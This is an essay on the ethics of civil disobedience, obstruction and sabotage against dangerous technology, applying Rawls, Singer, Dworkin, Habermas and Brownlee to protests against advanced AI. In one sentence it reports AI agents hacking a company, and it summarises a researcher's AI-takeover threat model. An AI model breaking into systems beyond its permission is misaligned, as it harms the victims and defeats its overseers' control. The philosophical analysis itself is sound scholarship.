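# Civil disobedience, uncivil disobedience and sabotage against dangerous technology

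## Kinds of resistance, and why breaking the law needs a justification

Civil disobedience is an open, non-violent and conscientious breach of law meant to change a law or policy, by people willing to face the legal consequences. Scholars usually credit the term to Henry David Thoreau, an American writer who for years refused to pay his state poll tax in protest against slavery, the extermination of Native Americans and the war against Mexico. He went to jail for it in 1846 and defended his refusal in an 1848 lecture that later activists and philosophers often returned to. Much of what they wrote concerns unjust laws, such as segregation or conscription. People who believe that a lawful technology endangers everyone object instead to something the law allows, and they have to decide how far beyond petitions and marches they may go to stop it. Opponents of advanced artificial intelligence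 now face this question, as campaigners against nuclear weapons and fossil fuels did earlier.

### The range of acts

Lawful protest includes speeches, petitions, donations, boycotts and authorised marches. In 2012, websites, search engines and online communities coordinated protests against two American anti-piracy bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the Protect IP Act, which they saw as a threat to free speech. Such protest can be loud, and a boycott can cost its target a lot of money, without anyone breaking the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* points out that the legal boundary can shift during a protest, since police can declare an assembly unlawful and order the crowd to leave, and that some places have laws against boycotts.

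Civil disobedience breaks the law. In 1955 Rosa Parks kept her seat on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, although a city ordinance required her to give it up to a white passenger. She acted openly, hurt nobody and did not run from the police, so her act was civil under the standard definition, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Critics dispute how open such an act must be. They have dropped the requirement of advance warning because, for example, anti-nuclear activists who announce a trespass on a military site will find the gate guarded.

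Conscientious objection is a refusal to do what a rule, order or job demands because one thinks it wrong. Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States refused to salute the flag, but did not ask anyone else to stop saluting it. Such a refusal may well be lawful. American law protects the Witnesses' refusal, and many legal systems exempt objectors from military service. The refusal also need not be open, since a conscript can refuse to his officers' faces or quietly disappear. Objectors usually aim to avoid taking part in a wrong rather than to end it, although Thoreau's refusal to pay tax had something of both aims.

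Obstruction means physically hindering an activity without damaging property or injuring anyone. For example, environmental activists have occupied land to prevent or delay the construction of oil pipelines. Such an occupation involves coercion, which means making someone act differently by imposing burdens or removing options rather than by persuading them. It can stop the builders without changing their minds. Some theorists hold that civil disobedience must stick to persuasion. But Martin Luther King, whose disobedience is now widely regarded as civil, came to think that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them.

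Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling property to stop or hinder its use. British suffragettes smashed windows and set fires before the First World War, and their leader Emmeline Pankhurst described herself in a 1913 speech as a soldier in a civil war against the state. Saboteurs often act in secret, since those who wait for the police can seldom act again. Philosophers disagree about whether damaging property is violence. Many now classify sabotage as uncivil disobedience, meaning principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive.

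Some resistance goes further and injures people. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a bystander who attacked a slave owner to let a runaway escape was committing a crime. The philosopher John Morreall defended such an assault in 1976 and called it civil disobedience, which stretches the term a long way. The only person hurt in his example is the slave owner, while he is doing the wrong that the attack is meant to stop.

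This order does not rank the acts by harm. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz observed that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may have far worse consequences than a minor act of vandalism. An act can also have one of these features without another. A boycott is coercive but lawful, and a man who burns his own draft card destroys something without coercing anybody. Anyone who objects to one of these acts therefore needs to say which feature they object to, because breaking the law and hurting someone are different grounds for complaint.

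### Why some people fear AI, and what the law says about it

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and opened by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many would die. If development continues as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip". In an interview published a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel,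 2026), he put the risk for the coming year nearer 10% than 1%. He argued that systems that help build their successors may improve so quickly that their developers lose control partway through. Slowing down at that point would be painful, he said, because the laboratories' security is too weak to keep a dangerous system from leaking or being stolen, and their methods of assessing risk may be too immature for them to notice the trouble in time.

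Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, though his fellow laureates are. When OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed leaky, badly designed test environments. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, also blamed bad engineering. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that no step in Hinton's argument is credible, from copying the brain in silicon to pooling what all the copies learn. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less dismissive. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, as something transformative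 but not a separate species. The philosopher Dan Williams leans towards the sceptics, but Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, concedes that they have no conclusive argument, and that their best points concern how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction. He adds that the worried camp has the better forecasting record on capabilities. In 2022 a group of forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. The worried camp's record is evidence about how fast AI will advance, but it bears only indirectly on whether fast AI would escape control.

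Whoever is right, developing advanced AI is still lawful. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules. The bill would set prison terms of up to 20 years, which their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, likens to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The same week President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that it would outlaw what the leading laboratories already build, going by the sponsors' description of current models.

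### Direct and indirect disobedience

That legal fact determines what kind of lawbreaking is open to an AI protester. Disobedience is direct when people break the law they oppose, as Parks did. It is indirect when they break a law they don't object to in order to protest a law or policy they cannot or dare not disobey, as when opponents of a war sit down in a government building and are arrested for trespass.

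Protest against a technology is nearly always indirect. A law that permits a company to train an AI model does not order anyone outside the company to do anything, so a protester has no order to refuse. She objects that a prohibition is missing, and since she cannot break a law that does not yet exist, she can only break a different one, such as the law of trespass or a traffic rule. Employees are told to build the technology, but by an employer and not by the state, and an employee who refuses is a conscientious objector who may have broken no law. Direct disobedience would become possible if, for example, a government conscripted engineers into an AI programme or made it a crime to publish warnings.

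Most theorists accept indirect disobedience because many wrongs leave protesters with no relevant law to break. Black Lives Matter activists cannot disobey police brutality. A same-sex couple cannot defy a ban on same-sex marriage by marrying, because the state won't register the marriage. The philosopher Carl Cohen still thought direct disobedience preferable, because onlookers can see at once what the protest is about.

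The AI protester has bigger difficulties than legibility. She cannot use one well-known defence of lawbreaking, which is that the law broken is unjust. King argued, following Augustine and Aquinas, that an unjust law is a perversion of law, and Suber (1999), in *Civil Disobedience*, concludes that any consent to obey the law does not extend to unjust laws. This defence covers someone who breaks a segregation ordinance, but not someone who blocks the door of an AI company and thinks the law of trespass is just. Nor can she use her prosecution as a test case. Suber notes that an American who wants a court to review an unjust statute often has to get arrested under it first, but a court trying her for trespass would review the law of trespass, not the permission to build AI. Her act also immediately disrupts a private firm and its staff, although her demand may be addressed to a legislature.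 Several theorists count private bodies such as banks, laboratories and factory farms among the legitimate targets of civil disobedience, but that extends the original idea and needs its own defence.

### The duty to obey, and its critics

On the traditional view, a protester who trespasses for a good cause, while accepting that the law of trespass is a good one, needs a justification because of political obligation, the general moral duty (if there is one) to obey the law of a reasonably just state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* distinguishes two cases. When the law forbids something already wrong, such as assault, political obligation is one more reason not to do it. But the law also forbids plenty of morally innocent conduct, and there the duty to obey is the only moral reason to comply. In both cases, breaking the law is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that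 its illegality counts morally against it but can be outweighed.

For a long time, the most popular argument for a duty to obey the law was that people have consented to it. Hardly anyone has expressly agreed to obey the state, so defenders of this argument say that people consent tacitly by living in a country and enjoying its benefits. Thoreau objected that only express consent counts.

Rawls appealed instead to a natural duty of justice. On this view, everyone owes support to just institutions, whether or not they agreed to give it, so the citizens of a reasonably just state ought to obey its laws. The argument gives a badly unjust state no claim to obedience, which seems right, but it leaves open how just a state must be before its citizens owe it obedience. It also has trouble explaining why a Canadian owes obedience to Canada in particular, when Sweden's institutions may be equally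 just.

A third ground is fairness, a principle that H. L. A. Hart was the first to formulate clearly, in 1955. *Fairness obligations and non acceptance of benefits* (2014) gives its moral basis as "mutuality of restrictions". When other people limit their own freedom by following common rules, someone who benefits from their restraint owes them the same in return. A fare-dodger, for example, wrongs the passengers who pay. But passengers choose to board the train, whereas nobody chooses to receive national defence or can give it back, and it is doubtful that a benefit people cannot refuse creates an obligation.

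Associative theories base the duty to obey the law on membership in a political community. They argue that a daughter has duties to her parents even though she didn't choose them, so a citizen may have duties to a state she didn't choose. The weak point is that if membership alone created the duty, the subjects of vicious states would have it too.

A. John Simmons, the best-known sceptic, examined the main theories of a duty to obey the law in a 1979 book and concluded that none succeeds. He thinks legal obligations are legitimate only where most or many citizens have accepted them voluntarily, and that at present they have not. Sceptics of this kind conclude, as Simmons writes in *Obligation, political* (2019), that all or most citizens have no political obligations, even in just or decent states. Fives replies in *Authority plurality and anarchist scepticism* that legitimate authority has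 several grounds, including distributive justice, and that other reasons can outweigh even a freely accepted obligation, as when someone has bound himself to an unjust regime. Still, no theory of the duty is widely accepted today, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* notes.

Two objections to lawbreaking can hold even if there is no general duty to obey the law. One is that lawbreaking is undemocratic, because a minority that has lost the vote, or has yet to win it, forces its view on everybody else. Critics have called this blackmail and moral self-indulgence. King answered that channels which are open in theory may be blocked in practice, and the system is then less democratic than the objection assumes. Thoreau answered that legal channels take too long. King's answer does little for an AI protester while members of Congress are proposing the ban she wants,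 unless she can show that money or secrecy has rigged the process. Thoreau's answer helps her much more, but only if Christiano is roughly right about the date.

The other objection concerns what would happen if everybody broke the law on conviction. Suber splits this into a prediction, that others will copy the lawbreaker and lawlessness will spread, and a point of principle, that what one group may do on conviction any similar group may do as well. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered the prediction by saying that there is no evidence of such spreading. Activists can answer the point of principle by saying that they follow a narrower rule, for instance to disobey only when obedience would do more harm. In theory, that rule stops the permission from extending to every group with strong convictions. In practice, each group estimates the harm for itself, so the rule would permit a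 lot of lawbreaking by someone who sincerely believes that vaccines are killing children.

Over roughly the past two decades, many theorists have stopped treating disobedience as presumptively wrong, a change the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "anarchist turn". Kimberley Brownlee and Robin Celikates begin by doubting the duty to obey the law. David Lefkowitz accepts a duty, but argues that people can meet it either by obeying the law or by disobeying it civilly. Candice Delmas goes further and argues that the usual grounds of political obligation, including fairness and the natural duty of justice, can require people to resist injustice, sometimes uncivilly. Others, including William Smith, still defend the presumption against disobedience.

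Even if Simmons is right that an act's illegality counts for nothing in itself, a company still has a claim to use its own building, and it is still wrong to smash someone's machine or break an engineer's arm, because these have moral grounds independent of the law. For AI protesters, scepticism about the duty to obey therefore makes the most difference to the mildest acts, such as a march without a permit, where illegality was nearly the whole objection, and almost no difference to sabotage or violence.

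## Rawls on civil disobedience, and whether it covers risk

John Rawls, who believed in a duty to obey the law, wrote the most influential modern defence of civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he works out which rules free and equal people would choose for their society if nobody could skew the choice in their own favour. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from the book, he asks how far those rules allow people to break the law.

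Rawls confines the question to a nearly just society, meaning a democracy that is mostly well ordered but still contains some serious injustices. He sees no difficulty in justifying peaceful resistance to a corrupt tyranny, because if any means of overthrowing it are justified, peaceful ones surely are. The problem arises for people who accept their constitution as legitimate, because their duty to comply with the majority's laws can conflict with their duty to oppose injustice. A protester who asks Congress to ban superintelligence is in that position, since she treats Congress as entitled to decide. Someone who thinks the technology companies control Congress is closer to what Rawls calls a militant. He doesn't examine the militant's case, though he says militant action is sometimes justified too.

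In *Disaggregating political authority*, Jubb (2019) argues that this division is too blunt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that Rawlsians treat a political order as legitimate or illegitimate as a whole, when a government can have a democratic mandate and still fail to protect everyone's basic liberties. If Jubb is right, an AI protester could accept Congress's authority over trespass and taxes but doubt its authority to let companies risk the lives of people in other countries.

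### The definition, and the reasons for it

Rawls requires civil disobedience to be public, non-violent, conscientious and political. He derives nearly all of these requirements from the idea that the disobedient person is speaking to the majority.

She makes a political appeal to the principles of justice behind the constitution, because she can expect her fellow citizens to share them. Her religion may motivate her, but she can't use it as her argument, since she has no right to demand that everybody accept it. She can't appeal to her own interests or her group's either. She acts in public and gives fair notice because, for Rawls, the act is a kind of public speech. She avoids violence because injuring people is incompatible with addressing them, and Rawls thinks that any interference with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the message. He isn't a pacifist, and he allows that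 forceful resistance may be considered if the appeal fails, but civil disobedience itself may only "warn and admonish", not threaten.

The other elements have to do with trust. Anybody can profess a deep conviction, and Rawls remarks that it is hard enough to be sure of one's own sincerity, let alone to prove it to strangers. So the disobedient person pays a price. By acting openly and accepting the legal consequences she gives a kind of bond, and she shows what Rawls calls fidelity to law, because she breaks one rule while respecting the system it belongs to. She does not have to agree that she deserves the punishment, and she may contest the charge in court. (Conscientious refusers need none of this, since they may have no hope of persuading anyone.)

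### When disobedience is justified

An act can fit Rawls's definition and still be wrong, so he adds three conditions. He offers them as presumptions because he expects exceptions.

The injustice must be substantial and clear, and Rawls uses his two principles of justice to decide which injustices qualify. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the right to vote, to worship and to move about. The second requires that everyone have a fair chance at desirable positions, and that economic inequalities benefit the worst off (the difference principle). Rawls would normally reserve civil disobedience for serious violations of equal liberty and blatant violations of fair opportunity. He would not use it against, say, a tax law that breaches the difference principle.

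Rawls gives two reasons. The main one is that violations of equal liberty are easier to see. When a law stops a minority from voting, anybody can see the wrong without studying the law's effects. Whether a tax law hurts the poor depends on economic theory, statistics and what Rawls calls "shrewd judgment and plain hunch". Reasonable people disagree about it, self-interest affects their judgment, and protesters find it hard to convince others of their good faith. The other reason is that Rawls expects lesser injustices not to "get out of hand" while equal liberty is secure, because people can use their liberties to reach a reasonable compromise. He doesn't deny that a bad tax law is unjust, but he thinks ordinary politics is the better place to fight it.

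Rawls also requires civil disobedience to be a last resort. Protesters must first have made the normal appeals in good faith and failed. They need not have exhausted every legal channel, which would be impossible because they could always appeal again. It is enough if past efforts show the majority to be immovable or apathetic. In extreme cases, Rawls does not require them to try legal means first. If a legislature outlawed the religion of a weak minority, for example, nobody could expect the sect to begin with ordinary political procedures.

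One of Rawls's conditions is that a minority coordinate its civil disobedience with other minorities. If one group may break the law because it has long suffered injustice and its appeals have failed, so may every group with the same history. If all of them did so at once, the disorder might damage the constitution they all depend on. The public can also consider only so many appeals at a time. Rawls's ideal solution is a political alliance in which the minorities agree to limit the total amount of disobedience. He admits that such an alliance would be difficult to arrange and that the problem may seldom arise. Because an injured minority is tempted to think its own claim as strong as any other group's, he thinks it is often wise to presume that the claims are equally strong, even when they are not.

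Rawls mentions possible injury to innocent third parties as a further consideration but doesn't develop it. He thinks civil disobedience makes a democracy more stable when his conditions are met. Victims of injustice who cannot disobey in this limited way, he argues, must either submit, which earns them contempt and more injustice, or resist in ways that tear the community apart. He therefore wants courts to consider the protesters' reasons and to reduce or sometimes suspend the penalty.

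### Singer's plea for reconsideration

Peter Singer objected early on to Rawls's demand for a clear injustice, in a chapter of *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973) that Bedau (1991) reprinted in *Civil Disobedience in Focus*. Singer questions why protesters may appeal only to principles that the community already accepts. If Rawls means an ideal conception of justice that includes every legitimate claim, Singer argues, his theory doesn't help anyone in an actual society. If he means the conception that some actual society holds, it can surely be improved, and disobedience might be a good way to get the majority to rethink it. Singer's example is cruelty to animals, which Rawls thinks is wrong but falls outside justice. Rawls therefore seems committed to saying that no amount of government-licensed cruelty could justify a sit-in, while a lesser wrong could if it were an injustice.

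Singer also doubts that violations of equal liberty are as easy to see as Rawls supposes. Several American churches have used hallucinogenic drugs in worship, but only one had legal permission when he was writing, and it is not obvious whether the others were being denied religious freedom. Most people think it obvious that children should not vote, but a century earlier respectable citizens found it just as obvious that women and black people should not.

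His own account starts from the problem that voting ignores how strongly people feel. A majority that hardly cares can outvote a minority for whom the matter is vital, or can fail to act because it has not noticed that anything important is at stake. By disobeying, the minority shows how much it cares and asks the majority to think again. It may even cause some inconvenience to test how much the majority cares. A majority that changes its mind over a little trouble was not very attached to its decision. If it puts up with the trouble, it evidently does care, and the protesters have to give up this kind of disobedience.

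Singer's account suits AI protest better than Rawls's because it covers a failure to legislate and doesn't require a violation of an agreed principle. But Singer's test measures how much people care, and both sides of the AI dispute care about not being killed by a machine. They disagree about whether that is likely. Protesters who go to jail show that they are frightened, which is a reason to look at their evidence again but is not itself evidence. The rule that protesters must stop once the majority has refused is also hard to accept for anyone who expects the refusal to be fatal.

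### The missile protests of 1983

In 1983 the United States was about to station Pershing II and cruise missiles in West Germany, and the German peace movement was planning blockades, human chains and die-ins. This is the closest precedent for AI in the philosophical literature, because the protesters thought the programme might get everybody killed, even though it was lawful and an elected government supported it.

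Ronald Dworkin discussed the case in a paper for a conference of the German Social Democrats in Bonn. He wanted a test that people could apply without first agreeing about the missiles, so he based it on the kind of conviction behind a protest rather than on whether the conviction was true. The test distinguishes arguments of principle, which concern somebody's rights, from arguments of policy, which concern what would be best for the community as a whole. Commentary's *Beyond the Law*, a review of the book in which the paper appeared, reports that he would have the law enforced leniently, if at all, against protesters who stand on principle. He thought the missile protesters were arguing about policy, since both sides wanted to prevent a nuclear war and disagreed about how. He therefore concluded that civil disobedience over the missiles was very hard to justify, whatever one thought of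 nuclear deterrence. He also suspected that such protests were a form of blackmail.

A test of this kind has much in its favor. If being right about a danger justifies a protester, then everyone who feels sure of a danger will claim the same justification, and the public will be able to judge them only by settling the original dispute. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply to Dworkin in the journal *Radical Philosophy* that borrows his title, welcomes his aim for that reason and rejects only his conclusion.

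Robert Goodin replied in 1987 that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrarily drawn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that people who disobey should pursue the common good, and may do so by protesting against international and climate policies. Stationing the missiles, for example, was a choice about how to deter the Soviet Union, which sounds like policy. But it also turned particular German towns into targets, and their residents might well have said that they had a right not to be made targets. A defender of Dworkin can answer that speed limits and hospital budgets also put lives at risk, so if every risk to life is a matter of principle, hardly anything is left for policy. This answer means that somebody has to say how large a risk must be, and how unfairly shared, before it violates a right, but it doesn't seem to me either to defend the line or to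 give a reason to drop it.

Jürgen Habermas, the German social philosopher, spoke to a Social Democratic forum that September. Habermas (1984), in *Herbst 83*, adopts Rawls's definition but asks more of the state. He argues that citizens in a constitutional democracy are expected to obey because they can see that the legal order deserves it, so the state can claim only qualified obedience. A law can pass through every proper procedure and still be illegitimate. Because any institution can fail to prevent this, the last safeguard is citizens who can recognise it and, if necessary, break the law. Habermas therefore treats civil disobedience as a test of a democracy's maturity, and says that a state that prosecutes it like ordinary crime has fallen into what he calls authoritarian legalism. Yet he doesn't want to legalise it, because he thinks protest without personal risk loses its moral force,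 and he warns that many protesters who look foolish today will still look foolish later.

Habermas concedes that the missiles did not obviously violate basic rights in the way segregation did, and he thinks it would be difficult to interpret a defence policy as a breach of the right to life. He doubts instead the majority's authority to decide. He quotes the constitutional judge Helmut Simon, who asked whether a simple majority is enough for a decision that a later majority cannot easily undo and that may be deadly for everyone if it is wrong. Habermas answers that majority rule keeps its authority only under certain minimal conditions, including that nobody belongs to a permanent minority and that the majority takes no irreversible decisions. He suspects that the justification for disobedience lies there. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists him with Rawls and Dworkin as excluding matters of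 policy from the grounds for civil disobedience, but this argument allows disobedience over a security policy.

Habermas's condition is too strong if taken literally. Dams, wars and closed power stations are also hard to undo, and a government that could never make an irreversible decision could not govern. He needs to limit the condition to decisions that are irreversible and would be catastrophic for everyone if they went wrong, and people will disagree about which decisions those are. In 1983 both sides agreed that nuclear weapons could destroy Europe, but Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan do not agree that AI could cause destruction on that scale.

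### Is a disputed risk an injustice?

Suppose ten people sit down in the lobby of an AI company. They give their names, tell reporters that they want Congress to ban superintelligence, and go quietly when the police arrive. They fit Rawls's definition as long as they are making an appeal and not trying to stop the company's work, since he distinguishes civil disobedience from obstruction. They probably also meet his coordination condition. Whether the sit-in is a last resort depends on how much time is left. The hardest condition for them to meet is that the protest must address a clear injustice.

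Imposing a risk on people can arguably be an injustice in itself. Someone who stores explosives under a block of flats, for example, wrongs the tenants even if nothing explodes. If building advanced AI carries a real chance of killing everyone, its developers are doing something similar to people who never agreed to it and who may get little of the profit. Many of these people cannot vote in the country where the company operates. Rawls's discussion of civil disobedience does not cover them, because he limits it to injustices within a single society.

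But people impose risks on each other all the time without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and few people think driving is unjust, because the risk to each pedestrian is small, most people benefit from cars, and voters can change the rules of the road. So whether imposing a risk is unjust depends heavily on its size. If Paul Christiano's estimates are roughly right, AI companies impose a far larger risk than drivers do. If LeCun is right that the risk of extinction is negligible, the ten people in the lobby are objecting to an ordinary business.

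If one applies Rawls's condition strictly, this dispute defeats the protesters' case. He wants injustices that people can recognise without an informed study of effects, and nobody can recognise a risk from future AI systems in that way. Nearly universal agreement that killing people is wrong is not enough, because Rawls says an appeal to shared justice works only if both sides think their principles support the same judgement in the case at hand, and here the two sides do not. The size of the possible harm does not make up for the lack of clarity either. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, but that figure does not make the injustice clearer to an opponent who disputes the 1%.

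The protesters' best answer is that one of Rawls's own reasons for the restriction fails in their case. He leaves unclear injustices to ordinary politics partly because he expects them not to get out of hand while people keep their liberties. Voters can repeal a bad tax law ten years later, but extinction is permanent. Habermas makes this point about irreversible decisions, and Rawls leaves room for it because he offers his conditions only as presumptions. Rawls's other reason, that the public must be able to see the wrong, still applies. How far the answer succeeds therefore depends on whether a credible but disputed danger can justify civil disobedience as a clear injustice can.

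The protesters could also complain that a few companies decide for themselves how much danger to expose everyone else to, a problem that is easier to see. Simon similarly asked whether the government could station the missiles without a formal law passed after public debate. The protesters' complaint requires only the weaker premise that the danger is credible enough for the public to have a say, and people who disagree about the odds might agree on that. It also supports a weaker demand, such as independent testing or a vote in Congress rather than a ban. But it still assumes that AI is special, because companies in a free country do not normally need a vote before they build something.

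### Last resort with a short deadline

The ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 made it harder to argue that legal means had failed, because a legislature with such a bill before it is not obviously apathetic or immovable. The protesters can reply that President Trump opposes controls of this kind and that the bill is far from becoming law. They can add, as the Stanford Encyclopedia does, that nobody knows when a last resort begins, because people can always keep using the same failed methods. Joseph Raz, who is stricter, thinks that citizens of a liberal democracy should use the legal channels, although he grants that individual acts of disobedience can be justified.

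The protesters' reply is stronger when there is a deadline, because a remedy that comes after the disaster is useless. Rawls accepts a similar argument for conscientious refusal, where a soldier need not carry out an evil order while he waits for an appeal to a higher authority. The argument is harder to apply to civil disobedience. The soldier's refusal takes effect at once, but a sit-in of Rawls's kind works by persuading the majority, which must then get the legislature to act. It therefore can't succeed if there is no time left to pass a law.

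So a short deadline helps the protesters' case only if Congress has enough time to act under their pressure but would not act in time without it. On Christiano's three-year horizon that is at least plausible, and they can say they have reached a last resort in the relevant sense. With a few months left, the only good reason to enter the building would be to stop the work, and Rawls's defence would no longer cover them. If the danger is decades away or doesn't exist, they should go on lobbying.

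### Other minorities with the same claim

The coordination condition restricts the movement very little while it is small, because ten people protesting in a lobby will not strain the constitutional system. Critics of Rawls add that a group may have no time to coordinate with others, or the others may refuse, and they don't see why that refusal should make the group's own protest wrong.

Rawls's advice to presume that other groups' claims are as good as one's own does cause a problem for the AI protesters. Bedau's collection mentions Operation Rescue, an American group that trespassed at abortion clinics because its members believed that lives were at stake. People who think that AI will soon cure cancer could say the same about delay, and hold sit-ins at the offices of politicians who want to ban AI. If a sincere belief that many will die is enough to justify civil disobedience, all of these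 groups qualify. The AI protesters can avoid this only by showing that their claim differs in kind, for instance because the harm would be irreversible and would fall on everyone, or because their evidence is better. The first argument does set them apart from most other groups, but the second depends on facts that are still in dispute.

### Does it matter that the target is a company?

Rawls wrote about disobedience aimed at laws and government policies, so theorists who also accept private companies as targets are extending his account. Whether a sit-in at a company needs this extension depends on whether the company is only the site of the protest or also its audience.

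If the protesters are addressing Congress, it matters little that the lobby is private. Rawls explicitly allows people to break trespass laws to protest against something else, and the civil rights movement held some of its best-known sit-ins at whites-only lunch counters. Those counters were themselves turning black customers away, though, so onlookers could see the injustice there, whereas visitors to an AI company see only people working at computers.

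Protesters who tell the company itself to stop fall outside Rawls's account, because they are not appealing to a majority of citizens. But the objection that lawbreaking is undemocratic has less force against them, since a company's plan to train a new model is not a democratic decision and outsiders have few legal ways to contest it. This reply is strongest if one thinks that companies which can endanger the public should be accountable to the public, as governments are. It is weaker if the law permits the work because voters and their representatives have considered the danger and chosen to accept it, since the protesters are then resisting that choice as well.

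They also have a practical reason to keep talking to Congress. If one company stopped on its own, its competitors could carry on, and the danger the protesters fear would remain.

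## Brownlee on conscience, refusal and the right to disobey

Rawls defends civil disobedience only against a clear injustice, and people disagree about whether AI protesters face one. Kimberley Brownlee, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that a free society should give some leeway to people who break the law out of sincere conviction, whether or not they are right. She thinks people who protest in public have a better claim to this leeway than people who quietly refuse to take part.

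### Why private refusal usually gets more tolerance

Unlike Brownlee, lawmakers and many philosophers rank conscientious refusal above civil disobedience. The German constitution forbids the state to force anyone into armed military service against their conscience, and most countries that provide abortion and contraception let medical staff refuse to take part. When Delmas (2015) gave these examples in *False Convictions and True Conscience*, 48 American states also let parents refuse vaccination for their children on religious grounds, and 20 of those accepted other personal convictions. People who commit civil disobedience seldom get such deference. Delmas notes that American judges generally stop juries from hearing evidence that a protest was necessary.

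Rawls gives part of the reasoning. The objector usually acts alone, does not try to engage anyone, and hopes never to have to disobey, while the civil disobedient belongs to a group and thinks strategically about its message. The objector therefore looks more modest. He also seems to carry a heavier burden, because a state that makes a pacifist shoot forces him to do what he thinks is murder, whereas protesters cleared from a blocked road can still write to the newspapers.

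Brownlee's *Expert Report* (2023), written for the trial of two climate activists in British Columbia, sets out another argument, about democracy, from Joseph Raz and Jeremy Horder, a former UK Law Commissioner. They would give some legal protection to private objectors but none to civil disobedients, because an objector wants to be exempt from something, while a civil disobedient challenges the legislature's right to decide for everybody and often chooses which law to break for tactical reasons.

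### The four marks of a sincere conviction

Brownlee thinks this ranking misunderstands what a sincere conviction is. She argues that people who sincerely believe a kind of conduct is morally wrong avoid it as far as they can (consistency) and judge it wrong when others do it (universality). They are also willing to bear the risks of acting on their belief (non-evasion) and to explain their reasons to others (dialogue). A conviction can have all four marks and still be mistaken. Brownlee reserves the word "conscience" for the practical skill of responding well to a moral situation.

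In *Reply to Critics*, Brownlee (2015) tries to derive the last two marks, non-evasion and dialogue, from consistency and universality. A woman who drops her principle whenever it becomes burdensome is not acting consistently, so consistency implies non-evasion. Universality implies dialogue because a judgement about other people's conduct has no practical force if she never voices it. Brownlee gives the example of an employee who is told to fire someone without cause and thinks it wrong but raises no question.

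By these criteria, open protest does better than private refusal. A protester who breaks the law in public and explains why risks arrest and opens herself to counterarguments. A religious doctor who quietly declines to perform abortions for rape victims avoids doing what he condemns, but he also avoids having to defend his view, and Brownlee calls him "probably morally self-indulgent". She adds that he too acts strategically, because keeping a breach of the law secret takes calculation.

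Thomas Hill, one of her critics, replies with a variation on the story of Thomas More, the English statesman who was executed after refusing to accept Henry VIII as head of the Church. Hill imagines a More who successfully hides his opposition and dies of natural causes. This More seems to have a sincere conviction, although he evaded the risk and told nobody about it. Brownlee answers that he is not fully committed to his conviction, because he is more committed to his family. But she accepts that people who never get the chance to speak, such as a castaway on an island, have sincere convictions if they would have defended them when challenged. Delmas objects that if people can meet the conditions without communicating anything, it is hard to see why communication is necessary.

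Hill's argument is stronger. A man can sincerely believe that something is wrong and love his children more, and Brownlee's answer shows only that the man ranks his commitments. Hill suggests that a court might ask for non-evasion and dialogue as evidence of sincerity, which keeps much of what Brownlee wants. A judge can't look into anyone's mind, so a protester who has taken a public risk gives the judge a reason to believe her. But then Brownlee can claim at most that the open protester's sincerity is easier to verify, since the quiet objector may be just as sincere.

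### A looser definition, and a right to be wrong

Brownlee defines civil disobedience as a deliberate breach of law, based on a steadfast personal commitment, that communicates condemnation of a law or policy to a suitable audience. She drops Rawls's requirements of advance warning, non-violence and fidelity to the legal system. She points out that requiring fidelity would exclude Gandhi, who wanted to end British rule in India. She still considers non-violence and fidelity when asking whether an act in a working democracy is defensible. The act must also be restrained, and she describes civil disobedients as trying to minimise harm and to persuade rather than coerce.

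Brownlee thinks an act of civil disobedience is justified only if it has a just cause, is a last resort, and is parsimonious, meaning roughly that it goes no further than the seriousness of the problem warrants. But she thinks people have a moral right to civil disobedience even when their acts fail these tests, whatever their cause or the regime they live under. She bases the right on respect for people as reasoning, feeling beings who form deep commitments and have a strong interest in expressing them.

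Raz thinks people can have a right to do something wrong, an idea the philosopher John Mackie considered a contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Raz's view, people hardly need a right to do what they ought to do, but they often need one to do what they ought not to. Brownlee gives the example of a stereo owner, who has a right to smash her stereo with a baseball bat. That right gives other people a reason not to stop her, but gives her no reason to smash it. Similarly, a right to civil disobedience limits what other people may do to the protester, without showing that the protest is a good idea.

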